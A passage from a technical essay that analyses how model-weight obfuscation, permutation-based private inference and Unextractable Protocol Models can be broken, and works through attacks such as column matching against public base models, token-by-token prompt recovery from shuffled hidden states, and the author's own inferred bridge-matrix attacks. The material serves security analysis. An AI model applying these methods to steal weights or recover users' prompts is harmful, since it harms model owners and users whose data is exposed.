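Unlike English text, a weight matrix on its own has no right order, which helps the defender. When an owner trains a network from a random start, any neuron could end up in any position, so every order of the columns is equally plausible. A thief who has only a single shuffled matrix therefore has no equivalent of the rule about Q and U. Sun and colleagues' proof requires all the possible originals to be equally likely, which is reasonable in this case as far as the order goes.

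A public base model removes that advantage. Zhou and colleagues find that the protected model's columns remain correlated with the base model's, so a thief can match the two sets of columns by similarity, using the base model as a codebreaker uses knowledge of English.

Shannon also explains why a huge number of keys doesn't help in such a case. A cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶. He calculated that a machine trying one key every microsecond would need trillions of years. But if each test can rule out half of the remaining keys, 88 tests are enough. By the same arithmetic, finding the order of a mid-sized language model's 768 columns would take about 6,260 tests. Halving the keys this way works only if the attacker can check part of the key without knowing the rest, which Shannon called "the crucial weakness of most ciphering systems".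 A thief who has the base model of a shuffled model can check where one column belongs without knowing where any other goes.

His remedy was to use a large part of the key on each small piece of the message. A permutation does the opposite, because the key decides where a column goes but doesn't change the numbers in it.

Hiding which public base model a vendor started from adds little protection to the shuffle. The choice of model is another design secret, and even with a thousand plausible candidates it would add only about 10 bits. Fingerprinting can also reveal it. A vendor that pre-trains its own base model and never releases it is in a much stronger position, because the thief has nothing to compare the columns with. But that vendor has to pay for the pre-training, which most vendors avoid by using a public model.

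### What outside testing has found

Published weight-obfuscation schemes have gone through the kind of testing Kerckhoffs wanted, and many have failed. Zhou and colleagues complain that designers typically declare a scheme secure after showing that a few obvious ways of undoing the obfuscation don't work. Other researchers have since found better ways, including one attack on schemes that add masks and another on schemes that permute and scale columns.

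Shannon wrote that many ciphers built to resist every known method of attack later led to new methods of attack, and that a designer has to be sure "no method whatever" will break the system easily. He suggested either describing the possible attacks in terms general enough to cover any method the enemy might use, or showing that breaking the cipher requires solving a problem already known to be laborious. Zhou and colleagues' list of four operations is a step towards such a general description, from the attacker's side. The experiments with locked weights and untrained surrogates don't take either approach.

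The schemes had these weaknesses before anyone published an attack, and keeping the designs secret would not have removed them. A vendor with a secret scheme of the same kind would have the same weaknesses and would be less likely to hear about them.

### Secrecy as an extra layer

Defenders of obscurity can reply that nobody proposes to rely on it alone. A hidden design could be one part of what security engineers call defence in depth, which means using several protections so that an attacker has to get through all of them.

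RAND's guidance broadly agrees, as long as the other layers come first. The 2024 report focuses on the weights, but acknowledges that the confidentiality of the architecture, training data and source code plays "a crucial role" in an AI system's security. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' central principle for protecting design knowledge is compartmentalisation, which means limiting how many people and machines hold all of it. They define five security levels for design knowledge and say that an organisation must also reach a suitable level for its weights. They suggest that an organisation might protect its weights at level four and its design knowledge at level two if it thinks the weights are the likelier target.

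Government guidance also starts with ordinary security. The US National Security Agency published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It asks organisations to make sure that the systems they run AI on have robust governance, a well-designed architecture and secure configurations. An attacker gains little from knowing that an organisation does these things.

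A vendor that ships its weights to customers gives up RAND's preferred protection, which is to keep weights behind interfaces that let staff use them but not copy them. The vendor is left with the obfuscation and whatever hardware protection the device has. If the obfuscation falls to an attack that takes a day, an attacker who doesn't know which of the sixteen combinations the vendor used would need at most sixteen days to try them all. It would probably take less, because Zhou and colleagues built their attack for the general combination of all four operations.

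### Delay as a benefit

A delay of sixteen days might still be useful. Shannon considered a cipher good if it holds up the enemy until the information is obsolete. Kerckhoffs had already rejected this argument. Some of his contemporaries held that battlefield orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough, especially if the army can change its key at will. He answered that many messages stay important for longer than a day, such as those from the commander of a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. He added that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every other message with the same key, and that an army on a long campaign can't count on changing its keys in time.

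A model's weights keep their value for as long as the model is worth using, which varies by model, and a thief needs to extract them only once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make a similar point about design knowledge, some of which gives an advantage for only weeks and some for years. A vendor that replaces its model every few months could gain something from a delay of a few weeks.

A hidden design is a poor way to get that delay, because it mostly slows the first attacker. Someone who works out how a product scrambles its weights can publish the method, and others can then start from it when attacking any device that uses the same design. If each device has its own key, each attacker has to start again. For the small image networks that Liu and colleagues simulated, even the first attacker would lose only the time it takes to train eight candidates.

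## The case that extraction need only cost as much as training

A delay helps only if the model loses value in the meantime. Pluralis instead aims to make extracting a working copy take at least as much computing power as training the model. Long and colleagues presented their design for this, Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs), in the main track of NeurIPS 2025.

Volunteers are unlikely to lend machines to a training run that costs millions of dollars unless they can earn something back, and the obvious way is to charge for using the finished model and share the income. That works only if people who don't pay can't use the model, a property economists call excludability. A participant who obtains all the weights can offer the model for free outside the group. The code, architecture and training data can all stay public, so UPMs meet Kerckhoffs's standard.

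Long and colleagues measure protection by the excludability ratio:

E = C(M′) / C(M)

M is the volunteers' model, M′ is the thief's copy, and C is the computing power needed to get each one. C(M′) includes the computing power the thief uses to take part. The copy counts as equivalent if it performs within a chosen tolerance of M, for example 0.5 points of perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text. At a perplexity of 20, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

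The ratio of extraction cost to training cost is 1 for someone who trains the model alone from the public code and data, and 0 for a thief who breaks in and copies the weights. It is close to 0 for a participant who rejoins under new names until they have collected every unprotected stage, because taking part costs very little compared with training. Long and colleagues think extraction is very likely infeasible for a thief at any ratio above 0.1.

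### Folding a rotation into two neighbours

At the boundary between two stages, let V be the last weight matrix of the earlier stage and U the first weight matrix of the later one, so the later stage multiplies V's output by U. At regular intervals the two machines do the following.

1. The earlier machine draws a random invertible matrix T, computes its inverse T⁻¹, and sends both to the later machine.
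2. The earlier machine replaces V with VT, and the later one replaces U with T⁻¹U. The model's output stays the same, because VT · T⁻¹U = VU.
3. Both machines throw T and T⁻¹ away.
4. At the next interval they repeat this with a new T, on top of all the earlier ones.

For example, suppose the earlier stage outputs (3, 1) and the later stage multiplies this by the column (2, 1), which gives 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. Let T be a quarter turn. The earlier stage now outputs (−1, 3), the later stage's column becomes (−1, 2), and the result is still (−1) × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 7. A thief who took the earlier stage before the turn and the later stage after it gets 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1 instead of 7.

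A permutation would also work as T, but it only moves numbers around, while a rotation mixes them. Long and colleagues draw T uniformly from the orthogonal matrices, which are the rotations and reflections. They point out that to a thief who sees only one copy, W′ = TW, every orthogonal T is equally likely. T leaves some quantities unchanged, as a permutation does, but volunteers train their model from scratch, so a thief has no public base model to compare the copy with.

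Transformers need one more piece. Each layer adds its input to its output, and the sum makes sense only if the machine has rotated both in the same way. UPMs therefore put an extra square matrix Q on the path that carries the input around the layer. Q starts as the identity, which changes nothing, and absorbs the transforms from both sides:

Q ← T_in⁻¹ · Q · T_out

Q makes theft harder because it ties a stage's two boundaries together, so a thief can't combine the front half of a stage from one day with the back half from another.

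To join an earlier stage taken at time t to a later stage taken at time t′, the thief needs the product of all the transforms in between, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix:

B = T(t+1) · T(t+2) · … · T(t′)

The participants at a boundary see each T as they apply it, and a dishonest one can keep a copy. So a thief who holds the earlier stage at time t and the later stage at t+1 knows B, which is T(t+1). If the gap is two steps or more, the thief lacks at least one factor of B. The protocol therefore makes every newcomer wait two steps before getting a stage. With a new transform every 30 seconds, the wait is a minute, and checking a newcomer's identity would take that long anyway.

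### The chance of collecting a matching set

Suppose 10,000 machines compete for 100 places, made up of ten stages with ten copies each, and the thief owns ten of the machines, a share p of 0.001. The earlier estimate of the risk without transforms becomes (pRN)^S, where R is the number of copies of each stage, N the number of time steps and S the number of stages.

If a stage's front and back matrices were independent, the thief would need each pair of neighbouring stages at nearly the same time, but could collect different pairs at different times. Long and colleagues call this partial incompatibility and put the chance of collecting every pair at ((N − 2)(3pR)²)^(S−1). With Q, they argue, the thief needs all the stages within three consecutive steps, because the known transforms reach only one step either way. The chance of that is about (N − 2)(3pR)^S, which grows in proportion to N −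 2 instead of (N − 2)^(S−1).

Their formulas, without the rounding, give these figures for the ten-machine thief:

| Protection | After 1,000 steps (about 8 hours) | After 10,000 steps (about 3.5 days) |
|---|---|---|
| No transforms | over 99.9% | practically certain |
| Partial incompatibility | 0.8% | 99.9% |
| Full incompatibility | 5 in 10 trillion | 5 in a trillion |

The last row depends heavily on p, the share of machines the thief owns. Long and colleagues list an honest majority among their assumptions, but their formula has a much stricter requirement, that 3pR stay below about 0.2. With ten copies of each stage, this means the thief can own at most 0.7% of the machines. With ten stages, a thief who owned 3% would have about a 0.6% chance in any three-step window and could expect to succeed within a few hundred steps. With a hundred stages, the same thief would have practically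 no chance.

These odds assume a protocol that reassigns every place at each step. Long and colleagues recommend stricter rules, under which a machine keeps the stage it first gets and the machines that have waited longest go first. Combined with the joining delay, these rules stop a thief from moving a machine to another stage within the three-step window, so the thief would need at least one machine for each stage at once.

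### Running and training with the transforms

In exact arithmetic, the transforms leave the model's answers unchanged, but computers round numbers, so each new transform adds a little error. Long and colleagues applied 10,000 transforms to two small open language models, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. With 32-bit numbers, perplexity on a set of Wikipedia text changed by less than 0.01. With 16-bit numbers, which many operators use to save memory, the errors built up until the models were useless. Keeping a high-precision copy on disk fixed this. The machine applies each transform to that copy and loads a freshly rounded version onto the GPU, so the 16-bit rounding errors don't accumulate.

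At one transform every 30 seconds, 10,000 transforms cover only three and a half days of service, and a year would take about a million. Long and colleagues derive an error bound that grows in proportion to the number of transforms when the transforms are orthogonal, so the high-precision copy should last for years. For matrices that stretch some directions more than others, the bound grows exponentially.

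They measured the cost on Llama-3.2-1B, serving four prompts of 1,024 tokens at once on an Nvidia A100 GPU. One transform took about 0.05 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating the random matrix. They report overheads of 3% in time, 0.1% in bandwidth and 10% in GPU memory. Since 0.05 seconds is less than 0.2% of 30 seconds, the 3% presumably covers many transforms, perhaps one per layer.

Transforming the weights during training restricts the choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam and AdamW, which are very common for language models, keep a running average of each squared gradient. A rotation mixes the gradients, and the average can't be rotated to match because squaring discards their signs. Long and colleagues use Muon, a newer optimiser that stores only an average of the gradients themselves. They trained three sizes of GPT-2 on 1.9 billion tokens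 of web text, with a transform every half a million tokens. The final losses were 3.27, 3.26 and 3.17 with transforms, against 3.28, 3.26 and 3.16 without. The transforms added 1.6% to training time and under 1% to memory use.

They also tried matrices that stretch as well as rotate, hoping to make a stolen copy harder to repair. Slight stretching did no harm, but stronger stretching ruined training, with final losses between 3.66 and 5.13. A machine could correct for the stretching by storing the product of all past transforms, but anyone who obtained that product could use it to undo the transforms exactly.

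### What it costs to repair a stitched copy

The claim that a thief must do nearly as much training as it takes to build a new model rests on one set of experiments. Long and colleagues treated every layer of Llama-3.2-1B as a stage and stitched together layers from different time steps, so that adjacent layers never matched. They did this once with Meta's published weights and once with a version they had trained themselves. The stitched models began with perplexities above 60,000, about as bad as an untrained network. Long and colleagues then trained them on web text. Reaching a perplexity of 20, close to the original's 19, took at least 60% of the tokens that a new model needed. Reaching 17 took about 80%, so the thief saves less training the closer the target is to the best achievable model.

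The test makes the attack easier by giving the thief every stage, but the thief then retrains all the weights, although only one square matrix per boundary is missing. For this model each matrix has 2,048 rows and columns, or about 4.2 million numbers, and all fifteen make up about 5% of the model's weights. A thief who understood the scheme could freeze the stolen weights and train only the missing matrices, much as Li and colleagues' attacker relearned a single matrix in TransLinkGuard. Long and colleagues don't report such an attack. It might well fail, because a model with fifteen wrong boundaries gives the training process little useful signal. Still, the 60% figure is for one method of repair, and a less demanding method may exist.

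A thief may also have fewer mismatched boundaries to repair if they hold several neighbouring stages at once. Long and colleagues mention that with only a few such boundaries, the best learning rate was close to the one for ordinary fine-tuning, but they report costs only for models with many.

A ratio of 0.6 also falls short of Pluralis' own threshold. Whether the shortfall matters depends on the cost of training. At RAND's figure of $78 million for GPT-4, extraction would cost $47 million at a ratio of 0.6 and about $8 million at 0.1. A rival company could afford $8 million, so the threshold of 0.1 looks too low.

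For small models, even the full cost of training is modest. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a public run in which Pluralis and 330 contributor nodes trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Together they processed about 170,000 tokens a second, at 63% of the efficiency of a data centre with Nvidia H100 GPUs. By those figures, about 26 H100s could have trained the same model in five weeks. If the code and data are public, a thief with that budget could train the model instead of stealing it.

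### Sending the same input twice

Retraining is the slow way to find a bridge matrix. The numbers that pass between stages, the activations, offer a much faster one. Let X(t) be the activations at a boundary at time t. If the same input goes through the model at t and again at t′, then

X(t′) = X(t) · B

The thief knows both sides of the equation and can solve for B. The solution is unique if X(t) has as many independent rows as B has columns. Each row comes from one token, so the thief needs at least 2,048 tokens for Llama-3.2-1B. A single batch of the size used in the overhead test has twice that many. Long and colleagues found this attack themselves and concede that it would bring the excludability ratio close to zero.

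They reply that this attack would almost never work in practice. A training run draws its text at random from a huge dataset, and a public service receives different prompts all the time, so the same input is very unlikely to turn up twice by chance. A thief who also controlled an earlier stage at both times could force a match by sending false activations from there. They argue that the other participants could catch this by comparing each machine's activations with its earlier ones and with those of other copies of the same stage. They expect the participants to expel the thief before the second attempt.

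Long and colleagues don't consider a thief who is also a customer. Once the volunteers sell access to the model, anyone can submit the same prompts twice. The activations are genuine, so comparing them with other machines' activations would not expose the thief. With ten copies of each stage and random routing, about one submission in ten would pass through the thief's machine, which is often enough. The thief could recognise the right batch because a rotation preserves the lengths of the rows and the angles between them. If this works, the thief can again collect stages one at a time, and the odds return to those in the table's first row. Operators could try to block repeated prompts, but that would be awkward for a public service.

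Training has a similar weak point if the system resembles Agora. Avraham and colleagues separate workers, who hold weights, from trainers, who hold none. A trainer picks the text, carries the activations from each stage to the next, and keeps a copy of them from every boundary until the gradients come back. If UPMs ran on such a system, a dishonest trainer could send the same text at two different times and record the activations at every boundary each time. The weights would have changed somewhat in between, so the bridges would be approximate.

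### Holding the same stage twice

A thief may not need the activations either. Long and colleagues don't discuss what a participant learns by holding one stage at two times far apart, so what follows is an inference from their equations. Apart from training updates, the last matrix of a stage changes only through the transforms:

V(t′) = V(t) · B

This has the same form as the equation for the activations. If V has full rank and the weights are otherwise unchanged, two copies determine B exactly. In the example with two numbers, only a quarter turn rotates the column (2, 1) to (−1, 2). Choosing T uniformly doesn't help, because the argument that all rotations are equally likely applies to a thief who has one copy and doesn't know the original. The thief can find the bridge at the other boundary in the same way from the stage's first matrix. Attackers of TEE-based schemes can make similar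 comparisons when an owner changes the secret but not the underlying weights.

This would undo the protection that Q provides. If the thief holds stages 4 and 5 together on Monday, and stages 5 and 6 together on Thursday, comparing the two copies of stage 5 gives the bridges at both its boundaries, so Monday's stage 4 fits Thursday's stages 5 and 6. At some point the thief has to hold both stages of each neighbouring pair at nearly the same time, which is the condition for partial incompatibility. Under the table's assumptions, the chance of success after three and a half days rises from 5 in a trillion to 99.9%.

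The inference is strongest for a finished model in service, because its weights don't change. During training, the updates made between the two copies would make the comparison less exact. The thief would have to look for the rotation that fits best, which should work poorly early on, when the weights change quickly, and better towards the end.

The rule that a machine keeps its stage creates a related difficulty. A thief whose machine stays in one stage can record every transform applied at both its boundaries and multiply them together, without solving equations or needing the weights to stay fixed. Long and colleagues count only the transforms that a thief learns at isolated moments. A thief who leaves one machine in stage 5 for a week could connect stage 4 weights taken on any day that week to stage 6 weights taken on any other. The joining delay would not prevent this. Moving machines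 between stages more often would limit what each one could record at a boundary, but it would also give thieves the variety of stages they want.

### From one machine to the internet

Long and colleagues ran their experiments as simulations on a single machine and acknowledge that real networks could change the overheads. They also leave out side-channel attacks.

The Agora run shows what real conditions have been like so far. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures over 40 days, so someone who kept rejoining under new names could easily go unnoticed. They present UPMs as an extension of their system, but they trained with AdamW, so the run can't have used the transforms as Long and colleagues describe them. New workers went to whichever stage was short of machines, whereas the probability formulas assume random assignment. A thief who could see where machines were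 leaving might guess which stage they would be assigned to next.

The run also did not depend on an honest majority of strangers. An undated snapshot of its live dashboard, Pluralis' *Agora*, shows Pluralis supplying 92% of the computing power and outside contributors 8%. Only Pluralis' machines did the averaging that keeps the copies of a stage in agreement, and Pluralis saved the checkpoints from which newcomers loaded their stage. Avraham and colleagues state that no single party has the full weights, but Pluralis could presumably have assembled them. Contributors to such a run trust one company, and UPMs would protect the model from the contributors much more than from Pluralis.

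The scheme makes most sense for models so expensive that almost no one can afford even 60% of the cost, and volunteers have not yet trained a model of that kind. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* concludes that slow connections are a greater obstacle to large runs than trust and coordination problems, which won't ultimately stop them. At the typical consumer upload speed of about 60 megabits a second, training a model of 671 billion parameters would take 5,000 years by the simplest method, in which every machine holds a full copy and exchanges updates. That method would also give each participant the whole model. Splitting the model into stages avoids this, and Agora cuts the traffic between stages about a hundredfold, but its model was nearly eighty times smaller than the one in Epoch's example.

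### A model that nobody can inspect

If UPMs worked as intended, they would also shut out people with good reasons to look at the weights. Long and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could inspect or disable the weights, which would rule out some safety evaluations and content controls, such as checking a model's activations for unwanted correlations. Operators could also use UPMs to host a harmful service without fear of a takedown or forensic investigation. Long and colleagues suggest that a varied group of participants should jointly monitor the model's behaviour, enforce usage rules, and log measurements that outsiders can check. Those participants, however, would earn money each time somebody used the model.

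## How many alignments an attacker must test

A thief trying to steal an Unextractable Protocol Model would collect enough numbers to solve for the right rotation, because there are infinitely many to guess from. Designers of permutation schemes still measure security by the number of possible guesses, which is n! for n columns. That count is correct only if the thief has to guess the whole order at once and learns nothing from a partly right guess.

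### Checking one column at a time

Suppose the thief has a reference set of n columns in the right order and can tell when a scrambled column matches one of them. Comparing each scrambled column with each reference column takes at most n² comparisons.

| Columns | Possible orders (n!) | Comparisons (n²) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 24 | 16 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 100 |
| 768 | about 10¹⁸⁸⁴ | 589,824 |
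| 4,096 | about 10¹³⁰²⁰ | 16,777,216 |

With three columns, trying every possible order is quicker than comparing columns in pairs. From four columns onwards, comparing pairs is quicker, and at the width of a real model the number of possible orders barely affects the attacker's work. Comparing two columns of 768 numbers takes 768 multiplications, so comparing all 768 × 768 pairs takes about 453 million, which a GPU finishes in well under a second. Shannon's halving argument gave a lower figure of about 6,260 tests, but it assumes that each test rules out half the remaining orders, and comparing one pair of columns usually rules out only one position for one column.

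Yuan and colleagues multiply the number of possible permutations across layers. For a model with 12 layers and a width of 768, their formula gives 36 secret permutations and about 10⁶⁷⁸⁰⁰ combinations. Multiplying is right if the attacker can only test all 36 permutations together. An attacker who can check each matrix against a reference can solve them one at a time, with 768² comparisons for each permutation, or about 21 million in total. Feed-forward blocks are usually four times as wide as the rest of the model, which raises the total to about 127 million.

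### Pairing off the columns

A comparison usually gives a degree of similarity, not a yes or no, and two scrambled columns may both look most like the same reference column. Take these scores:

| | Scrambled column 1 | Scrambled column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference column A | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Reference column B | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Both scrambled columns, 1 and 2, resemble A more than B. If the thief takes the highest score first and pairs A with 1, B has to go with 2, and the scores total 1.00. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives a total of 1.65, so that matching is more plausible overall.

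Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. Given an n-by-n table of scores, the task is to choose n cells, one in each row and each column, so that the total is as large as possible. There are n! ways to choose the cells, one for each ordering of the columns, but the Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best choice exactly without testing them all. It adds columns to the matching one at a time, and when a new column needs a row that is already taken, it re-pairs the earlier columns to get the best total. Modern versions take a number of steps proportional to n³, so a laptop can solve the problem for 768 columns in seconds.

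The algorithm requires each pair to have its own score, so that the score of a whole order is the sum of its pair scores. An attacker who could only score complete orders would have no table of pair scores for the algorithm to use.

### How often unrelated columns look alike

Checking columns separately works only if wrong pairs rarely score as well as right ones. The usual score is the cosine similarity of two columns, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For random columns, it is easy to estimate how far an unrelated pair's score will be from 0.

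Rotating the coordinate axes until one column lies along the first axis changes no angles, and that column's cosine with a random column of length 1 is then the random column's first coordinate. The squares of the random column's 768 coordinates add up to 1, so each square is 1/768 on average, and a typical coordinate is about 1/√768, or 0.036, above or below zero. A thief comparing 768 scrambled columns with 768 reference columns tests about 589,000 wrong pairs, and the chance that any of them has a cosine above 0.2 is under 1%.

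Correct pairs have cosines well above that level. If, since the reference copy was made, a column has changed by a random vector r times its own length, its cosine with the reference is about 1/√(1 + r²).

| Size of the change, relative to the column | Cosine of the right pair |
|---|---|
| A tenth | 0.995 |
| Equal | 0.71 |
| Five times | 0.20 |
| A hundred times | 0.01 |

A change as large as the column itself still leaves the right pair about twenty times further from zero than a typical wrong one. The change in the last row is about as large as the random numbers that Zheng and colleagues add to the weights in PermLLM, and at that size the right pair can't be told apart from the wrong ones.

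Real columns are not random, however, and training can push many of them in a common direction. This would raise the cosines of unrelated pairs, although a thief can reduce the effect by subtracting the average column first. The estimate also depends on the length of the columns. With 16 numbers per column, a typical unrelated cosine is 0.25, and among 16 such columns about five wrong pairs would have cosines above 0.5. The thief would make more mistakes on a layer that small, but the layer also has far fewer possible orders.

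### What a known input gives away

The thief has even less work to do with an exact copy of some numbers as they were before the permutation scrambled them. As in the three-neuron example, the thief can recover the order by finding each number of one list in the other. If no two numbers in a list are equal, sorting both lists does this for 768 numbers in about 14,700 steps. Cryptographers call this a known-plaintext attack.

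Yuan and colleagues concede that a scheme with one permutation is vulnerable. If the cloud company knows a user's input x and its shuffled form xπ, it can recover π "with d times column matching", where d is the model's width, and then unscramble every matrix that relies on π alone. STIP adds further permutations in each layer to prevent this, and Yuan and colleagues conclude that the weights are then safe from the attack. They apply the attack only to users' data because, they argue, if somebody had already leaked the weights there would be nothing left to steal.

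That argument overlooks approximate copies of the weights. Yuan and colleagues say that they built both of their own services, a campus security chatbot and an assistant for car cabins, by fine-tuning openly available models. A cloud company that knows π can undo the shuffled rows of a matrix such as

W_q′ = πᵀW_qπ₁

and get W_qπ₁, in which only the columns are out of order. It can then compare those columns with the same matrix in the public model. The public model serves as a known plaintext with some noise, and the table of cosines above suggests that the noise would have to be very large to prevent a match. ArrowMatch, an attack by Wang and colleagues, relies on comparisons of this kind.

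### Decoding prompts one token at a time

The best-known demonstration that the factorial overstates an attacker's work concerns users' prompts. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that helps run a language model and sees its shuffled hidden states. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model holds for one token after a given layer. The company follows the protocol but tries to work out the prompt.

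Trying every possible prompt is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ prompts of 50 tokens. But most current language models are decoder-only, so each hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it. The attacker can therefore guess the prompt one token at a time.

1. Run the model on every token in the vocabulary, one at a time, and find the token whose hidden state matches the first one observed.
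2. Keep that token, try every possible second token after it, and find the one that matches the second hidden state.
3. Continue to the end of the prompt.

This takes at most 100,000 × 50, or five million, short runs of the model. Thomas and colleagues also used the model under attack to suggest likely next tokens, and tried those first. This cut the average number of tokens tried per step to about 100, and a 50-token prompt took around two minutes.

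Shuffling the numbers inside each hidden state barely slows the attack, because the attacker can sort both lists before comparing them. *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, an account of the same work for general readers by Pal, Choi and colleagues, gives the example of the state (0.3, −0.5, 0.6, 0.1) and its shuffled form (0.6, −0.5, 0.1, 0.3). Both become (−0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6) when sorted, so the attacker never has to look for the permutation. If the scheme also shuffles the order of the tokens, the attacker compares each candidate with all the remaining states. This works because only one state depends on the first token alone, only one on the first two, and so on.

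Thomas and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, using hidden states from six layers of two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. With both kinds of shuffling, they recovered 99.0% to 99.9% of prompts perfectly from Gemma and 97.6% to 98.9% from Llama. The main obstacle was that the same computation gives slightly different results on different hardware, so they accepted a match when the two lists were close enough. The results suggest that different tokens rarely give similar lists, which this method requires.

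The attack exposes prompts, not weights. The attacker must already have the model's weights, or at least a shuffled copy that runs. In STIP and a similar scheme, Centaur, the company running the model lacks the table that turns tokens into numbers. Thomas and colleagues point out that many models reuse this table as their final matrix, which the company has in shuffled form. Otherwise, they note, the company could build its own table by watching many requests.

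They also tested whether changes to the model would stop the attack on Gemma. They scored each reconstruction from 0 to 1 by how much of the original text it contained in the right order. They used LiveBench, a broad test of language models, to measure how much the changes damaged the model.

| Change | Reconstruction, no shuffling | Reconstruction, both shuffles | LiveBench, relative to the original |
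|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100.0% |
| Slight noise in the input (σ = 0.01) | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Stronger noise (σ = 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random list of numbers before the prompt | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

Shuffling combined with slight noise stopped this version of the attack without harming the model. Thomas and colleagues warn that a better attack might still succeed, and their ICML paper *Hidden No More* (2025) reports that the attack stays effective against defences that add noise and those that shuffle.

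These results bear on weight matrices whose rows and columns are both shuffled. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (2026), which proposes a more elaborate scrambling scheme, describes the core of the attack as sorting to remove one permutation, then matching nearest neighbours to recover the other. A thief could try the same on weights by sorting each column, which removes the effect of the row order, and then matching the sorted columns with a public model's. But any two columns of 768 weights have similar distributions, so they look much alike once sorted, and fine-tuning adds noise. I expect this to work much less well than comparing columns whose rows are already in order.

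### Centaur's contrary claim

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CENTAUR*, reached the opposite conclusion about shuffled hidden states. They wrote that nobody had yet broken the shuffling and that no computer could try all 768! keys. They also argued that a known-plaintext attack fails because a token's hidden state changes with the words around it, so an attacker who knows the state in one sentence can't match it exactly in another.

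Experiments by Luo and colleagues seemed to support this. They gave the attacker full access to the developer's part of the model and tried three published methods of reconstructing text from hidden states, on BERT-Large and GPT-2-Large. Averaged over four points in the first layer, the methods recovered between 38% and 91% of the text from the original states. From the shuffled states they recovered between 0.4% and 6.4%, about as much as from random numbers. The researchers then searched for the permutation itself, using a genetic algorithm and a gradient-based method. Even when they guided the search by how well each candidate order reconstructed the true text, which no real attacker could know, it stalled at 28%.

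The disagreement arises because the attacks check different things. The first three methods weren't designed for shuffled states. The searches judged a whole order at a time, and a huge number of possible orders does protect the secret against that kind of attack. Thomas and colleagues test one token at a time and don't need the order. The surrounding words don't act as noise either, because the attacker has already decoded the earlier words and can compute their effect. This last point holds for GPT-2 but not for BERT, where each hidden state also depends on later words.

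One of Luo and colleagues' control experiments suggests that their search was weak. They guided the genetic algorithm by the distance between the candidate order and the true one, yet it recovered only 11% of the text. If that distance counts misplaced columns, an attacker who knew it could swap pairs of columns, keep the swaps that reduce it, and find the true order in roughly n² tries. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a scheme based on random permutation can't directly achieve theoretical security, and rely on these experiments instead.

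### When the user is the attacker

Zheng and colleagues had noticed that shuffling leaves the set of numbers unchanged, so an attacker could in principle try every input until one produced the same set, but they thought this would take exponential computing power. They added that in PermLLM the shuffled numbers go to the user, who already knows the prompt.

A user who sees a layer's results might learn about its weights. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Shuffling is Not Enough*, examined systems where the server computes each layer's matrix product on encrypted data, and the user's computer decrypts the result and applies the activation. To hide its weights, the server shuffles the results and adds a little noise. Kim and Lee prove that for a layer with d inputs, d + 1 queries reveal exactly a summary of the layer that doesn't depend on the order of the results. For example, the user can send all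 zeros to get the layer's constants, then switch on one input at a time to get that input's weights in shuffled order. The noise doesn't prevent this because it must be small enough for the system to give correct answers.

Kim and Lee recovered the summaries of every matrix layer in ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with 5,712 queries and no errors. The queries add up across layers, as the column comparisons do. A summary may be less than a working copy, but Kim and Lee report that it can identify a model, trace which model it was derived from and improve other extraction attacks. Tracing is a useful first step for a thief who doesn't yet know the base model.

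### When the factorial does measure the work

Some secrets have to be guessed whole. With a modern cipher such as 128-bit AES, decrypting a message with a key that has a single wrong bit produces gibberish, so someone trying keys can't tell that the other 127 bits were right. The number of possible keys then measures the work of finding the right one by trial.

A shuffled model comes closest to forcing a thief to try every order if its owner never released a base model, because the thief can then only assemble the whole model in some order and compare its answers with the deployed model's. A random order puts one column in the right place on average, however many columns there are, so almost every guess gives a useless model and no hint about which columns to move. The numbers of possible orders for each layer also multiply together in that case. This doesn't prove that the thief has to try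 n! orders, because somebody may still find a way to check one column or one layer without a reference.

Thomas and colleagues describe a similar case for hidden states that they have not been able to break. PermLLM uses it at some steps, shuffling the numbers for all the tokens together in one pool, so the attacker can no longer sort one token's list. Checking whether a candidate token's numbers all appear in the pool would probably not help much either. For 50 tokens with 4,096 numbers each, the pool holds 204,800 numbers, and since the attacker has to accept near matches, a wrong token's numbers would also have matches in the pool.

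## Matching protected weights to a public base model

A thief without a reference model may face close to n! possible column orders, but most thieves can download the public model that the owner started from. Wang and colleagues presented an attack called ArrowMatch at USENIX Security 2025. It compares the protected model's scrambled columns with those of its public base model, then puts the scrambled columns back in order and restores their lengths. The resulting copy is nearly as accurate as one made from the plain weights.

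### How far fine-tuning turns a column

A weight column is a list of numbers, so it has a length and a direction, like an arrow. ArrowMatch relies on the direction. Wang and colleagues compare two directions by their cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

They fine-tuned three models, using four datasets, and compared the columns of each result with those of its base model.

| Public column compared with a protected column | Average cosine distance | Approximate angle |
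|---|---|---|
| The column it started from | 0.0006 | 2° |
| The next closest column | 0.7999 | 78° |
| A random other column | 0.9951 | 90° |

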